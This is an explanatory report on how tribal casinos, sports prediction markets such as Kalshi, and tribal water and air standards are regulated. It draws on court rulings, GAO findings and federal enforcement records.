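Speakers at a Senate hearing in July 2011 gave different counts of the people who regulate tribal casinos (Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, *Enforcing the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act*, 2012). Senator Daniel Akaka cited about 2,800 tribal regulators, 500 state regulators and 100 at the federal commission. Tracie Stevens, who then chaired the commission, gave 5,900 tribal and 640 state regulators, and a tribal regulator put the tribal number at about 4,000. Akaka's tribal figure matches the one in the tribal gaming association's economic analysis for 2004, so it may have been out of date. The witnesses may also have disagreed about which casino employees count as regulators.

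In every count, most of the regulators work for tribes. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) refers to more than 5,000 tribal regulators, compared with 140 full-time employees at the Commission.

State regulators are spread very unevenly. GAO's figures for fiscal year 2013 include these:

| State | Class III operations | State regulatory staff | State spending |
|---|---|---|---|
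| New York | 5 | 49 | $4.5 million |
| Arizona | 23 | 100 | $9.7 million |
| California | 62 | 136 | $20.1 million |
| Oklahoma | 116 | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Colorado | 3 | 0 | $0 |

Many of Oklahoma's operations consisted of a few slot machines at a travel centre, which explains some of the gap but not all of it. GAO classed seven states as active regulators, eleven as moderate and six as limited. The active states had only about a quarter of national tribal gaming revenue. Montana, a limited regulator, told GAO that its compacts capped the number of machines and that it saw no need to do more.

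Tribes pay for nearly all of this regulation. According to the tribal association, they spent $422 million on it in 2013: $319 million on their own agencies, $83 million on state regulation and $20 million on the federal commission. That was about 1.5% of the industry's revenue. The federal fee was 0.08% of assessable revenue in fiscal year 2025 and raised $33.2 million.

An average of 1.5% seems low, but the burden varies widely with the size of the operation. In 2013 about 17% of operations earned more than 70% of the revenue, and a small bingo hall still needs an audit and background checks. Several tribal officials told GAO that state oversight had become too extensive now that the tribes had their own expertise, although most described good working relations. GAO did not estimate how much fraud state oversight prevents, and without that estimate nobody can say whether it is over-regulation.

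### A state that refuses to bargain

The Act requires states to negotiate compacts in good faith. As Congress wrote it, a tribe could sue a state that did not. A federal court could then give the two sides 60 days to agree, after which a mediator would choose between their final offers. If the state still refused, the Interior Department would write the casino's rules.

The Seminole Tribe sued Florida under this procedure in 1991. In *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Congress could not use its power over commerce with tribes to strip a state of its immunity from suit. The tribe could not sue the governor instead, the majority reasoned, because Congress had written a detailed remedy against states and courts should not add a different one against officials. States still had a duty to bargain, but a tribe could no longer enforce it against a state that claimed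 immunity. Florida and the tribe did not have a lasting compact until 2010.

The Interior Department tried to repair the Act in 1999. Under its new rule, a tribe whose lawsuit failed because of state immunity could ask the department directly for permission to open a casino. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in a Texas case in 2007, and another did so in a New Mexico case in 2017. Both held that the department could step in only after the court finding and mediation that Congress had required.

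Other measures closed part of the gap. Some states, including California, agreed to be sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court found that California had bargained in bad faith with the Rincon Band by demanding a share of casino revenue for the state's general budget. The Interior Department later wrote the rules for Rincon's casino, and by 2015 three tribes were operating under rules the department had written. The federal government can also sue a state on a tribe's behalf, because states have no immunity from federal suits, but the tribe then depends on federal lawyers to take up its case.

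Elsewhere, tribes settle for class II games, which were the only tribal gaming operations in four states in 2014. A state that refuses to bargain may therefore end up with gambling that it cannot regulate. Alabama claimed that the Poarch Band's bingo machines were class III and sued to stop them. Federal courts dismissed the suit without deciding the machines' class.

A state that can refuse without consequence can also charge for its consent, like the second permit seller in Buchanan and Yoon's parking lot. GAO found that 169 of the 276 compacts in effect in October 2014 required tribes to share revenue with the state, at maximum rates from 3.5% to 25%. The Interior Department allows this if the state makes a valuable concession in return, such as promising that nobody else in the area may run a casino. Otherwise it treats the payment as an illegal tax.

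The department has been reluctant to block these deals. From 1998 to 2014 it received 516 compacts and amendments and rejected 19, most often over revenue sharing. In 60 other cases it let the 45-day deadline pass, and the Act then treats the compact as approved to the extent that it is lawful. GAO read the 26 letters the department sent about those compacts, and 19 raised concerns about revenue sharing, so the department let some terms take effect even though it doubted they were legal.

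A federal court wrote in 1999 that the Interior Secretary appeared to be evading responsibility by letting compacts be approved through silence, knowing that silence would be practically impossible to review. Courts have generally dismissed challenges to compacts approved this way, because the tribe or the state is an essential party and no one can force it to join the lawsuit. This resembles the pattern Buzbee described, except that the law named one official to decide.

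### Control standards that no federal agency could impose

Because casinos handle large amounts of cash, much of their regulation consists of internal controls, such as rules on who may open a cash box, who counts the money and which cameras must be running. In 1999 the federal commission issued minimum standards for these controls, covering both class II and class III games. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, who run a casino in Arizona, objected when federal auditors came to check their class III games. The commission fined them, and they sued.

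In *Colorado River Indian Tribes v. National Indian Gaming Commission* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Act gave the commission no power to set control standards for class III games, which Congress had left to tribes and states to settle in compacts. More than 80% of tribal gambling operations offered class III games in 2014, so the decision removed federal control standards from most tribal casinos.

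Senator John McCain, a co-author of the Act, thought Congress needed to respond. At the 2011 hearing, he pressed Tracie Stevens on whether the commission wanted new legislation, a question he had first asked seven months earlier. She answered that she was still consulting tribes and expected to continue for another six months. Congress has not changed the division of power that the court found in the Act.

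Many compacts set control standards for class III games. Tracie Stevens told the committee that 15 of the 24 states with class III compacts required tribes to have controls as strict as the federal ones, and that these states accounted for 83% of revenue. GAO later counted fewer, with three states' compacts requiring tribes to follow the federal standards and nine requiring tribal standards at least as strict. Arizona's compacts contained their own standards. Fifteen California tribes chose to write federal enforcement into their ordinances, which allowed the commission to police their class III games.

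The commission also learns more about class III games than its powers suggest. Most tribes with both classes of game send it one control report that covers both, to avoid the cost of separate reports.

One weakness of this patch was that many compacts referred to federal standards that the commission could no longer update. The standards dated from 2006 and assumed analogue reporting, although machines had become digital. If the commission withdrew them, some compacts would refer to rules that no longer existed. In 2018 the commission published new standards as voluntary guidance and suspended the old ones without deleting them, so compacts could still refer to the old text.

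Binding controls on a casino floor therefore depend on what one tribe and one state agreed to, and on whether either of them checks compliance. If the state has no inspectors, only the tribe can check.

### A casino that was not on Indian land

In November 2010 the Bay Mills Indian Community opened a small casino in Vanderbilt, Michigan, about 125 miles from its reservation. The tribe had bought the site with money from a land-claims settlement and argued that this made it Indian land. Michigan disagreed and sued to close the casino.

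The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act lets a state sue a tribe over class III gambling that violates a compact, but only when the gambling is on Indian land. In *Michigan v. Bay Mills Indian Community* (2014), Michigan argued that the tribe's casino was not on Indian land, so the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the tribe kept its immunity. As a result, a state could sue a tribe over an illegal casino on a reservation but not over one outside it, where the state has much more power. Justice Kagan's majority opinion acknowledged that this was odd but left it to Congress to fix.

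The federal commission's authority is also limited to Indian land, and government lawyers had concluded in 2010 that the Vanderbilt site did not qualify. If they were right, the commission, which was created to regulate tribal casinos, had no authority over this one.

Kagan listed several options Michigan still had. It could deny the casino a licence and then seek a court order against the tribal officials responsible, or prosecute the people who ran the casino or gambled there. It could also ask for a waiver of immunity the next time it negotiated a compact. *Bay Mills* therefore left a smaller gap than it first appears, at least for a state willing to prosecute. In any case, a federal judge ordered the casino closed in 2011, less than five months after it opened.

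### How strict the oversight is in practice

Ernest Stevens, then chairman of the tribal association, told the 2011 hearing that tribal gambling faced "more stringent regulation and security" than any other gambling in the country. Rand and Light made the narrower claim that tribal gambling was the only legal gambling in the United States with regulators at three levels of government. They also reported that some critics thought the federal commission was underfunded and too deferential to weak tribal regulators, while others accused it of overriding tribal authority.

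Kevin Washburn, a law professor and former general counsel of the federal commission, has argued that states have a conflict of interest in regulating tribal casinos. The revenue-sharing figures make this plausible. A state that receives a quarter of part of a casino's revenue has a reason to keep the casino busy, while one that runs a lottery or taxes commercial casinos may prefer that tribal casinos struggle.

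Tribes have a conflict of interest too, since they own the casinos they regulate. They usually answer that the owner loses the most from theft. That is a good reason to trust them to guard the cash, but a weaker reason to trust them when a customer disputes a jackpot that the casino would have to pay. Rand and Light noted that tribal gaming commissions are usually independent of the tribe's political bodies, although the tribe funds them.

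The federal commission has imposed little punishment. Its chairs issued 100 notices of violation from fiscal year 2005 to 2009, but only seven in the next five years. Of the 119 violations cited over the decade, 95 involved late or missing fees, fee statements or annual audits, and only two concerned unauthorized use of gambling revenue.

Better behaviour by casinos cannot explain most of that fall. From 2010 the commission's chairs preferred training and warning letters to formal action, and in 2012 the commission began to handle most late fee payments with fines. GAO compared two cases of missing audits. The chair issued a notice after four months in 2008, but after 16 months and two warning letters in 2014.

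The 2014 case involved the Picayune Rancheria of the Chukchansi Indians in California, where rival factions were fighting over control of the tribe. A month after the notice, armed men from one faction entered the casino. The federal commission closed it as a threat to public safety, and California obtained a court order against it under the compact. Both outside regulators acted within days of the armed entry, although the missing audit had led only to letters for more than a year before that.

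GAO also reviewed a random sample of 50 visits by federal staff, who found deficiencies in 33 of the 74 areas they examined, including six of seven surveillance reviews and 13 of 34 reviews of background checks. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the commission's own risk ratings cover every operation. The share it rated as high audit risks fell from 38% in 2009 to about 25% from 2011 to 2013. However, 12% of operations were high risks in at least four of the five years from 2009 to 2013, so some problems went unfixed for years.

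The warning letters were hard to assess because the commission kept poor records of them. It sent 16 in fiscal years 2013 and 2014. GAO could confirm that two had led the tribe to fix the problem. The commission supplied no record of what happened after eight of the others.

The evidence supports the criticism that a sizeable minority of tribal casinos had weak controls and that the federal commission was slow to follow up. It does not show that the casinos commonly cheat customers or launder money. Ernest Stevens said that the FBI and the Justice Department had repeatedly testified that organized crime had not substantially infiltrated them. But Senator John Barrasso pointed out at the same hearing that the commission's compliance reports did not assess how casinos dealt with theft and crime.

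More recent figures look similar. In fiscal year 2025 the commission made 700 site visits, some of them virtual, but assessed internal controls at only ten operations. It sent nine warning letters, five of them about missing financial audits, and took one enforcement action. Its auditors worked 14% fewer hours than the year before. The commission attributed the drop largely to travel restrictions, a smaller staff and a hiring freeze. The freeze saved taxpayers little because tribal fees fund the commission.

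Federal enforcement then stopped, because the Act lets only the commission's chair punish violations and the post has been vacant since January 2026. Peters (2026), in *Watchdog for $46 billion tribal gambling industry can't enforce the law*, reported in August that the last enforcement action was dated 12 January, the day the acting chair's term expired, and that President Trump had not nominated a replacement. Without a chair, the commission cannot cite a casino, order an emergency closure or approve a new tribal gambling law. It also has no one in that post to speak for it while tribes sue companies that sell sports contracts by phone to people on reservations.

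An earlier chair prepared for such a gap when he resigned in February 2024 by giving the vice chair emergency powers to close casinos and propose fines. According to a bulletin from the National Indian Gaming Commission (2024), however, a chair cannot delegate all of the office's powers.

The vacancy has delayed business as well as enforcement. The Iowa Tribe of Oklahoma opened a Harrah's-branded casino in April and planned to have Harrah's parent company run it. Only a chair can approve the management contract, so the tribe's small government staff has been running the 175,000-square-foot casino while paying for the brand.

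The tribes' own regulators have carried on. In a column in the trade magazine Indian Gaming that called for a new chair, the tribal association wrote that day-to-day regulation "will not skip a beat" without one. That is plausible because tribes employ most of the regulators. But no tribal or state official can use the chair's powers, so no federal regulator can now punish a tribe that fails to police its own casino. In Colorado and the other states that do no monitoring, there may be no outside regulator monitoring tribal casinos.

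## Sports prediction markets

The companies that sell sports contracts by phone deny that they are gambling businesses. Kalshi, a New York company and one of the largest, describes itself as a financial exchange. It argues that only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, has authority over trading on its platform, so no state or tribe can require a gambling licence. Most of the federal appeals courts that have ruled on the question disagree with Kalshi, and New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle it.

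### The same bet at an exchange and at a sportsbook

Kalshi offers event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), an appeals court ruling for Nevada, uses the example of the Las Vegas Raiders winning a game by more than 7.5 points. Suppose a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents. A customer who thinks the chance is better than 40% buys 100 of them for $40, and someone who disagrees takes the "no" side for $60. After the game, whoever was right collects the $100, less fees. If the Raiders start well and the price rises to 70 cents, the first customer can sell early for a $30 profit.

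At Caesars Sportsbook, the same customer could bet $40 on the same result at 3-to-2 odds. If the Raiders won by eight, Caesars would pay $100, including the $40 stake. Many sportsbooks also let customers cash out early.

Caesars and Kalshi differ mainly in who takes the side opposite a customer. Caesars sets the odds and pays the winners itself. Kalshi matches customers with each other and charges a fee, although it sometimes takes part in the trades, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026).

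Event contracts can have a commercial use. A shop owner could buy contracts that pay out if an earthquake hits the city, as a crude form of insurance. But sports made up more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue, and the company has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

### How an exchange approves its own contracts

A sportsbook needs a state's permission before it takes a bet. Futures exchanges also needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract until Congress dropped that requirement in 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. An exchange can now "self-certify" a contract by filing a written statement that the contract complies with the law, and it can start selling the contract on the next business day.

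The CFTC does examine the exchange itself, and took nine months to approve Kalshi's in 2020. But Kalshi listed its first sports contracts through self-certification in January 2025, a month after a competitor did the same.

The legality of those contracts was doubtful. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress let the CFTC prohibit event contracts on war, terrorism, "gaming" and a few other subjects if it found them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC then adopted Rule 40.11, which barred exchanges from listing any contract that involved gaming. The rule did not define "gaming", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) points out. It allowed the CFTC to put a contract through a 90-day review and ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime.

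By April 2026 the CFTC had not used that power against any sports contract. On 4 December it approved a replacement for the rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). For nearly two years, exchanges sold contracts on football games while a federal ban on gaming contracts went unenforced.

### Three claims to authority

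The CFTC bases its claim on the word "swap". In ordinary finance, a swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments to shift a risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Dodd-Frank defines the term much more broadly, to include any contract whose payment depends on the "occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence" of an event associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it approves. Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law* describes a court brief in which the agency argued that sports contracts are swaps and that state gambling laws therefore cannot apply to them.

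States rely on their police power, which has long covered gambling. In 1992 Congress barred them from authorizing sports betting, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2018, and nearly 40 states had legalized some form of it by July 2025. Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop selling sports contracts within months of the first ones.

Tribes rely on the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which requires a compact with the state for sports betting on a reservation. A customer who uses a prediction market on a phone there bypasses both the compact and the tribe's licence. In a brief reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, tribes argued that Congress could not have intended to repeal the Act when it defined a swap. Many tribes also give the state a share of casino revenue in exchange for exclusivity, which is worth less when an app serves the whole state. Outside its reservation, a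 tribe has to rely on the state to enforce that exclusivity.

### What each regime requires

The choice of regulator matters because the rules differ so much. New Jersey serves here as the example of a state.

| | New Jersey sportsbook | Tribal sportsbook | CFTC exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum age** | 21 | Set by tribal law and the compact, usually 18 or 21 | None in the statute; Kalshi began by accepting customers at 18 |
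| **Gambling tax** | 19.75% of online betting revenue | No state tax, but many compacts share revenue | None |
| **Integrity** | Must report suspicious betting; no bets on New Jersey college teams | Tribal commission, and the state if the compact says so | Contracts must not be easy to manipulate |
| **Problem gambling** | Must turn away people on the state's self-exclusion list | Varies by tribe and compact | No public self-exclusion list |

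A licensed New Jersey sportsbook owes the state $19.75 million in gambling tax on $100 million of online sports revenue. A prediction market exchange that earns the same amount from the same customers owes none, though both pay ordinary income tax. But exchanges have duties that sportsbooks lack, such as giving traders impartial access to their markets.

### How the appeals courts have ruled

The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, each cover a group of states. In their Kalshi rulings so far, judges have decided whether the company's case was strong enough for a preliminary injunction, which would protect it from state enforcement while the lawsuit continued. None of these rulings is a final judgement.

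In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), barring New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against the company's sports contracts. The majority thought the contracts were plainly swaps, because the result of a game has financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers and television networks. New Jersey argued that the relevant field was gambling, which states have always regulated. The majority said it was trading on federally approved exchanges, where Congress had left no room for state rules. It also found that New Jersey's ban conflicted with federal law, since Congress had created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state regulation and the ban would bring that patchwork back.

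In that court, Kalshi needed only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which the Third Circuit defines as less than an even chance.

Judge Jane Roth, who dissented, looked up a Carolina Panthers game on Kalshi and found that she could bet on the winner, the margin, the total points, or whether a particular player would score a touchdown, just as on the sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel. She accused the majority of treating Kalshi's registration and branding as "acts of alchemy" that turned gambling into futures trading. She also argued that, under the definition of a swap, two neighbours who bet on a local ping-pong match would be committing a felony, because the match has a financial consequence for whoever wins the bet and ordinary people may trade swaps only on approved exchanges. The majority called such scenarios far-fetched and noted that regulators could narrow the definition.

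Roth left the meaning of "swap" undecided. She would have ruled for New Jersey because the presumption against preemption is especially strong for gambling, and because federal Rule 40.11 already banned these contracts, so a state ban could hardly obstruct federal policy. She quoted Senator Blanche Lincoln, who told the Senate in 2010 that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling". Lincoln has since joined a brief supporting Kalshi in this case.

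The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada in August. It agreed with Kalshi that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction over swaps displaces state law, but held that sports contracts are probably not swaps. It reasoned that the Super Bowl is an event, but its winner is only the outcome of that event. The judges also doubted that Congress would have overturned decades of gambling law through a broad definition in a Wall Street reform bill. The court relied on Rule 40.11 as a second reason for its ruling.

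Events and outcomes are hard to distinguish. A touchdown is something that occurs, and the winner of an election is as much an outcome as the winner of a game. The court sent the question of Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial judge. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* adds that the ruling did not specifically address another part of the statutory definition, which covers contracts "commonly known to the trade" as swaps.

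Tribes have had mixed results in court. In November 2025 a federal trial judge in California denied a request by Blue Lake Rancheria and other plaintiffs because they had not shown that the court, rather than the CFTC, could decide whether Kalshi's contracts broke the commodities law. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for two California tribes. Its Nevada decision had already helped them. Meggesto (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*, noted that one of the judges in the Nevada case had expressly recognised tribes' historical role in regulating sports gambling.

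Later that September, Ohio and Tennessee won in the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). That court also held that sports contracts are not swaps, and added that the states could enforce their gambling laws even if they were swaps. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the CFTC, had filed a brief supporting the states that contradicted the agency's current position, according to The Defiant's *Gensler Files Brief Arguing Sports Prediction Markets Fall Outside CFTC Swap Rules*. On 2 December, Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases*, reported that the court had denied rehearing and that none of its judges had asked for a vote.

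Maryland became the fourth state to win when the Fourth Circuit ruled against Kalshi, 2–1, on 17 November. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Kalshi said this showed that its opponents had "no unified coherent legal argument" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). The states have indeed won on several different theories, but Kalshi has to defeat all of them.

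### Utah's felony charges

In late October 2026, the CFTC, a federal agency, sued to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Vladeck reports that Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies the next day.

Utah prevailed in practice, at least for now. *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (Gouker, 2026) reports that the state dropped the charges after Kalshi stopped offering sports contracts and some others there. The CFTC has also sued Louisiana over its shutdown of prediction markets.

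### Before the Supreme Court

New Jersey filed its petition in *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026), No. 26-299, with the Supreme Court on 2 September. The docket lists supporting and other outside briefs from 39 states, 145 tribes and tribal organizations, and the National Football League. The Cabazon Band, whose bingo halls led to the 1987 ruling on tribal gambling, filed its own brief. Kalshi obtained two extensions and responded on 7 December. As of 8 December, the Court had not acted on the petition.

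Kalshi asked the Court to reject New Jersey's request for now and to order the Sixth and Ninth Circuits to reconsider their rulings in light of the CFTC's new rules. If the justices do want to intervene, Kalshi suggested that they decide only whether federal law displaces state law and leave the definition of a swap for later. Gouker observes that Kalshi would benefit from better rulings in the lower courts and that delay would postpone a possible defeat. Nevada wants a decision sooner and, although it won its own case, has backed a petition by Kalshi's rival exchange Crypto.com (No. 26-344).

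The new rules may help Kalshi less than it hopes. Replacing Rule 40.11 removes one of the Ninth Circuit's two reasons but leaves the one about events and outcomes. The CFTC has also proposed refining the definition of a swap, which Congress gave it the power to do. If sports contracts became swaps, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would favour Kalshi, because that court accepted that federal law displaces state regulation of swaps on approved exchanges. This would not help Kalshi under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because that court held that states could regulate the contracts whether or not they were swaps. Judges may also reject the CFTC's definition, because since 2024 courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they must respect any discretion that Congress gave an agency.

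### Can a national exchange have fifty regulators?

Kalshi asks in its brief whether the federal government or "fifty different states" should regulate these markets. AI developers make a similar case for a single national rule.

The practical argument is better than it first seems, because an exchange has to match each customer with another, while a sportsbook can easily serve a single state by taking the other side of every bet. If New Jersey requires all the betting to take place within its borders, a New Jersey buyer at 40 cents needs a New Jersey seller, and a small market may not have one at a reasonable price. Kalshi also argued that excluding residents of a state would break the CFTC's rule on impartial access.

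Roth answered that the rule stops an exchange from discriminating within a group of customers but does not require it to offer every market in every state. The state's lawyer said that Sporttrade, a smaller company, has sold event contracts in New Jersey while following both sets of rules. States can also share customers by agreement, as New Jersey and Nevada already do for online poker.

In Buchanan and Yoon's parking lot, any permit seller can keep a driver out altogether, whereas Utah's refusal deprived Kalshi of its sports customers in Utah but left the other states' markets open. New York may be different because Kalshi is based there. According to a headline from The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026), the company says that a proposed New York order could shut the exchange.

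The strongest evidence of over-regulation is the CFTC's own conduct. The Defiant reports that the agency has been pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions, while states threaten to punish exchanges that admit their residents. Companies therefore face contradictory demands. Still, a ruling for either the CFTC or the states could create a uniform rule. If the Supreme Court held that sports contracts are not swaps, every exchange would know it needed state licences, as national sportsbooks do now. Getting them would be expensive, but the sportsbooks have shown that it is possible.

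### Choosing a regulator by choosing a name

The states complain that Kalshi sells sports bets but calls them swaps, and so picks the regulator with the lightest rules. The similarity between Kalshi's swaps and sports bets supports this complaint, as does the behaviour of its competitors. DraftKings and FanDuel, which already held state licences and knew what they cost, opened their own prediction markets in December 2025.

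Parisi and colleagues' theory predicts this when any one regulator's permission is enough. Kalshi argues that federal permission is enough, and with self-certification a company hardly needs to ask for it. The states argue that an exchange also needs a state licence.

It is fair to call the CFTC's rules the "lightest" on tax, age and addiction, but less fair on market manipulation, which the agency exists to prevent. States also have money at stake, because they tax the sportsbooks that Kalshi competes with. That can't explain Utah's position, because Utah allows no gambling and so has none to tax.

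If the label decides the matter, the effects could go well beyond Kalshi. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* warned that this logic would displace all state and tribal gambling regulation. The Third Circuit replied that Kalshi made no such claim. But another company could make it, and the court did not say what the limit would be.

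### What the CFTC can police

The CFTC had about 700 employees in 2024 to oversee all American futures and swaps markets, far fewer than tribes employ to regulate their casinos. As Roth noted, the agency has no expertise in sports gambling.

The CFTC's best tools are against cheating. Exchanges may not list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", and Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* describes an advisory in which CFTC staff applied that standard to event contracts. Some of Kalshi's contracts look vulnerable, such as one on which song would open the Super Bowl halftime show, which the performer and dozens of other people know in advance. To catch them trading, the CFTC has to know who they are. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, two years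 after Kalshi began selling sports contracts.

The CFTC can still prohibit a gaming contract. Its new rule replaces the blanket ban with a public-interest test, according to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. But the agency seems unlikely to use the test against ordinary sports bets, since its June draft would have largely permitted contracts on the outcomes of games (Greenberg Traurig, *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*). Gayed also reports that on 3 December the CFTC proposed strict rules on advertising to the public, the closest it has come so far to addressing the concerns of a gambling regulator.

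If an exchange cheats a customer, the customer could probably still sue, since even the Third Circuit accepted that federal law leaves room for fraud and negligence claims. People who lose more than they can afford on an honest market, whether a sportsbook or an exchange, have little to sue over and depend on rules that stop them from betting. Someone who has joined New Jersey's self-exclusion list cannot open an account with a licensed sportsbook there. New Jersey can't make Kalshi check the list while the Third Circuit's ruling stands, and the CFTC doesn't require Kalshi to check it.

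## Water and air standards on reservations

Pollution law can let a government regulate pollution from outside its borders, whereas New Jersey has so far failed to apply its gambling rules to an exchange that serves its own residents. In the 1990s, a small New Mexico pueblo set water quality standards for its stretch of the Rio Grande, and the city of Albuquerque, whose sewage plant is about five miles upstream, had to accept a permit that met them. Congress made this possible by letting tribes do much of the work that states do under federal environmental law. Most tribes with reservations have not taken on that work, and their waters often have no standards.

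### How a tribe comes to be treated as a state

The Clean Water Act limits discharges in two ways, according to the EPA's *Federal Baseline Water Quality Standards for Indian Reservations* (2023). The EPA sets technology-based limits for each kind of factory or sewage plant as a national minimum, and states write water quality standards for their rivers and lakes. Each standard lists the uses the water should support, such as fishing or public supply, sets limits on how much of each pollutant the water may contain, and includes a policy against letting clean water get worse. If a plant meets its technology-based limits but the river would still miss its standard, the agency that writes the plant's permit must set stricter limits. Most states issue these permits themselves, under the EPA's supervision.

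The Clean Air Act divides the work similarly. The EPA sets national limits for common pollutants such as ozone, and each state writes a plan to meet them.

When the EPA approves a state's programme, it usually excludes Indian country and runs the programme there itself, for example by issuing discharge permits on reservations. But it has written water quality standards for only one reservation, the Colville in Washington State. With a few exceptions, other reservations have standards under the Clean Water Act only if the tribe adopts them.

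According to the EPA, Congress allowed tribes to qualify to run programmes under the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1986, the Clean Water Act in 1987 and the Clean Air Act in 1990. To qualify under the Clean Water Act, a tribe must be federally recognised, have a governing body that carries out substantial governmental duties, seek powers that concern the waters of its reservation, and be capable of running the programme. The tribe applies to the EPA, which notifies neighbouring governments and generally gives them 30 days to comment on the tribe's claim of authority.

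Approval makes the tribe eligible to set standards but doesn't put any in force. The tribe still has to write them, hold a public hearing, adopt them under its own law and submit them to the EPA, according to the National Association of Wetland Managers' *FAQs*. The EPA then has 60 days to approve them or 90 days to reject them.

From then on, the tribe's standards count in federal permit decisions just as a state's do. Before a federal agency can license or permit a project that would discharge into an eligible tribe's waters, it also needs the tribe to certify that the project meets water quality requirements.

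The tribe does not automatically gain the power to issue discharge permits. The Navajo Nation became the first tribe eligible for that power in October 2026, when the EPA approved its application. *Navajo Nation Becomes the First Tribe Eligible to Administer Clean Water Act* (Wild, 2026) described this as one step closer to running the permit programme, since the EPA must still approve the programme itself.

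Few tribes regulate air. As of January 2025, the EPA listed eight tribes with approval for their own air plans and four for operating permits, compared with 84 for water standards. But a tribe's choices about air can affect its neighbours too. In 1977 the Northern Cheyenne in Montana persuaded the EPA to give their reservation the strictest protection against new air pollution. The neighbouring Crow Tribe, which wanted to develop its coal, objected and lost in court.

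### Albuquerque's sewage and Isleta's river

The EPA granted the Pueblo of Isleta treatment as a state in October 1992 and approved the tribe's water standards that December. The standards were stricter than New Mexico's. The uses they protected included ceremonies that involved immersion in the river and swallowing some of the water.

Albuquerque discharged treated sewage into the Rio Grande under an EPA permit, which the agency began revising to meet the Pueblo's standards. City engineers estimated that compliance would cost $60 million to $250 million. American Banker's *Rio Grande Carries Albuquerque, N.M., to Court Battle* reported that the higher figure would add 40% to an average monthly water bill of $25. The city sued the EPA and lost, both at trial and in the Tenth Circuit's *City of Albuquerque v. Browner* (1996). The case was the first court challenge to a tribe's standards under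 the Act.

The city argued that a tribe could not set stricter standards than the federal government. The Act expressly preserves a state's right to do so, but Congress left that section off the list of provisions under which tribes count as states. The court found the omission ambiguous and deferred to the EPA, which read the section as only recognising a power that states already had. Tribes, as sovereigns, already had the same power, and Congress had not taken it away.

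Albuquerque also objected that the Pueblo was enforcing its rules outside its borders. The court replied that the EPA was using its own authority, which covers dischargers inside and outside the reservation. In 1992 the Supreme Court had accepted that the EPA could hold a sewage plant in Arkansas to the standards of Oklahoma, the state downstream. The 1987 amendment applied the same provisions to tribes. The Pueblo's standard covered only water inside its reservation. The city's legal duty came from its permit, which the EPA wrote so that the river would meet that standard when it reached Isleta.

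The judges also rejected the city's claim that the EPA should have demanded a sound scientific basis for each of the Pueblo's limits. The agency had to check only that the limits were strict enough. It could approve limits stricter than required without reviewing the science, because Congress had meant standards to push dischargers towards better technology.

The city had already settled the practical dispute in April 1994, when it agreed with the Pueblo, the state and the EPA on a four-year permit that applied the Pueblo's standards. The judges took the agreement as a sign that the standards could be met, despite the city's claim that meeting them was impossible.

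If the plant violates its permit, the EPA can order it to stop and seek fines. The Pueblo or an affected resident can also sue, but any fines go to the U.S. Treasury. A person who became ill from the water would need to bring a separate claim for damages under state law.

### Wisconsin's lake beds and a new legal basis

In 1995 the EPA granted treatment as a state to the Sokaogan Chippewa, who harvest wild rice from a lake on their small reservation. A company was planning a zinc and copper mine upstream. Wisconsin challenged the band's authority, arguing that the state owned the beds of the reservation's lakes, so the band could not regulate the water above them.

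In *Wisconsin v. EPA* (2001), the Seventh Circuit held that owning a lake bed does not decide who may regulate the water. The band depended on its waters for food and income, so pollution by outsiders would harm its welfare seriously enough to meet the *Montana* test. The court accepted that its ruling gave the band some power over activities off the reservation. In 2003 the band and a neighbouring tribe bought the mine site, ending the project.

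The *Montana* test still made applications difficult, especially where non-members owned a lot of land on the reservation. Each tribe had to show that what those owners did could harm it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA described its own approach to approvals as cautious.
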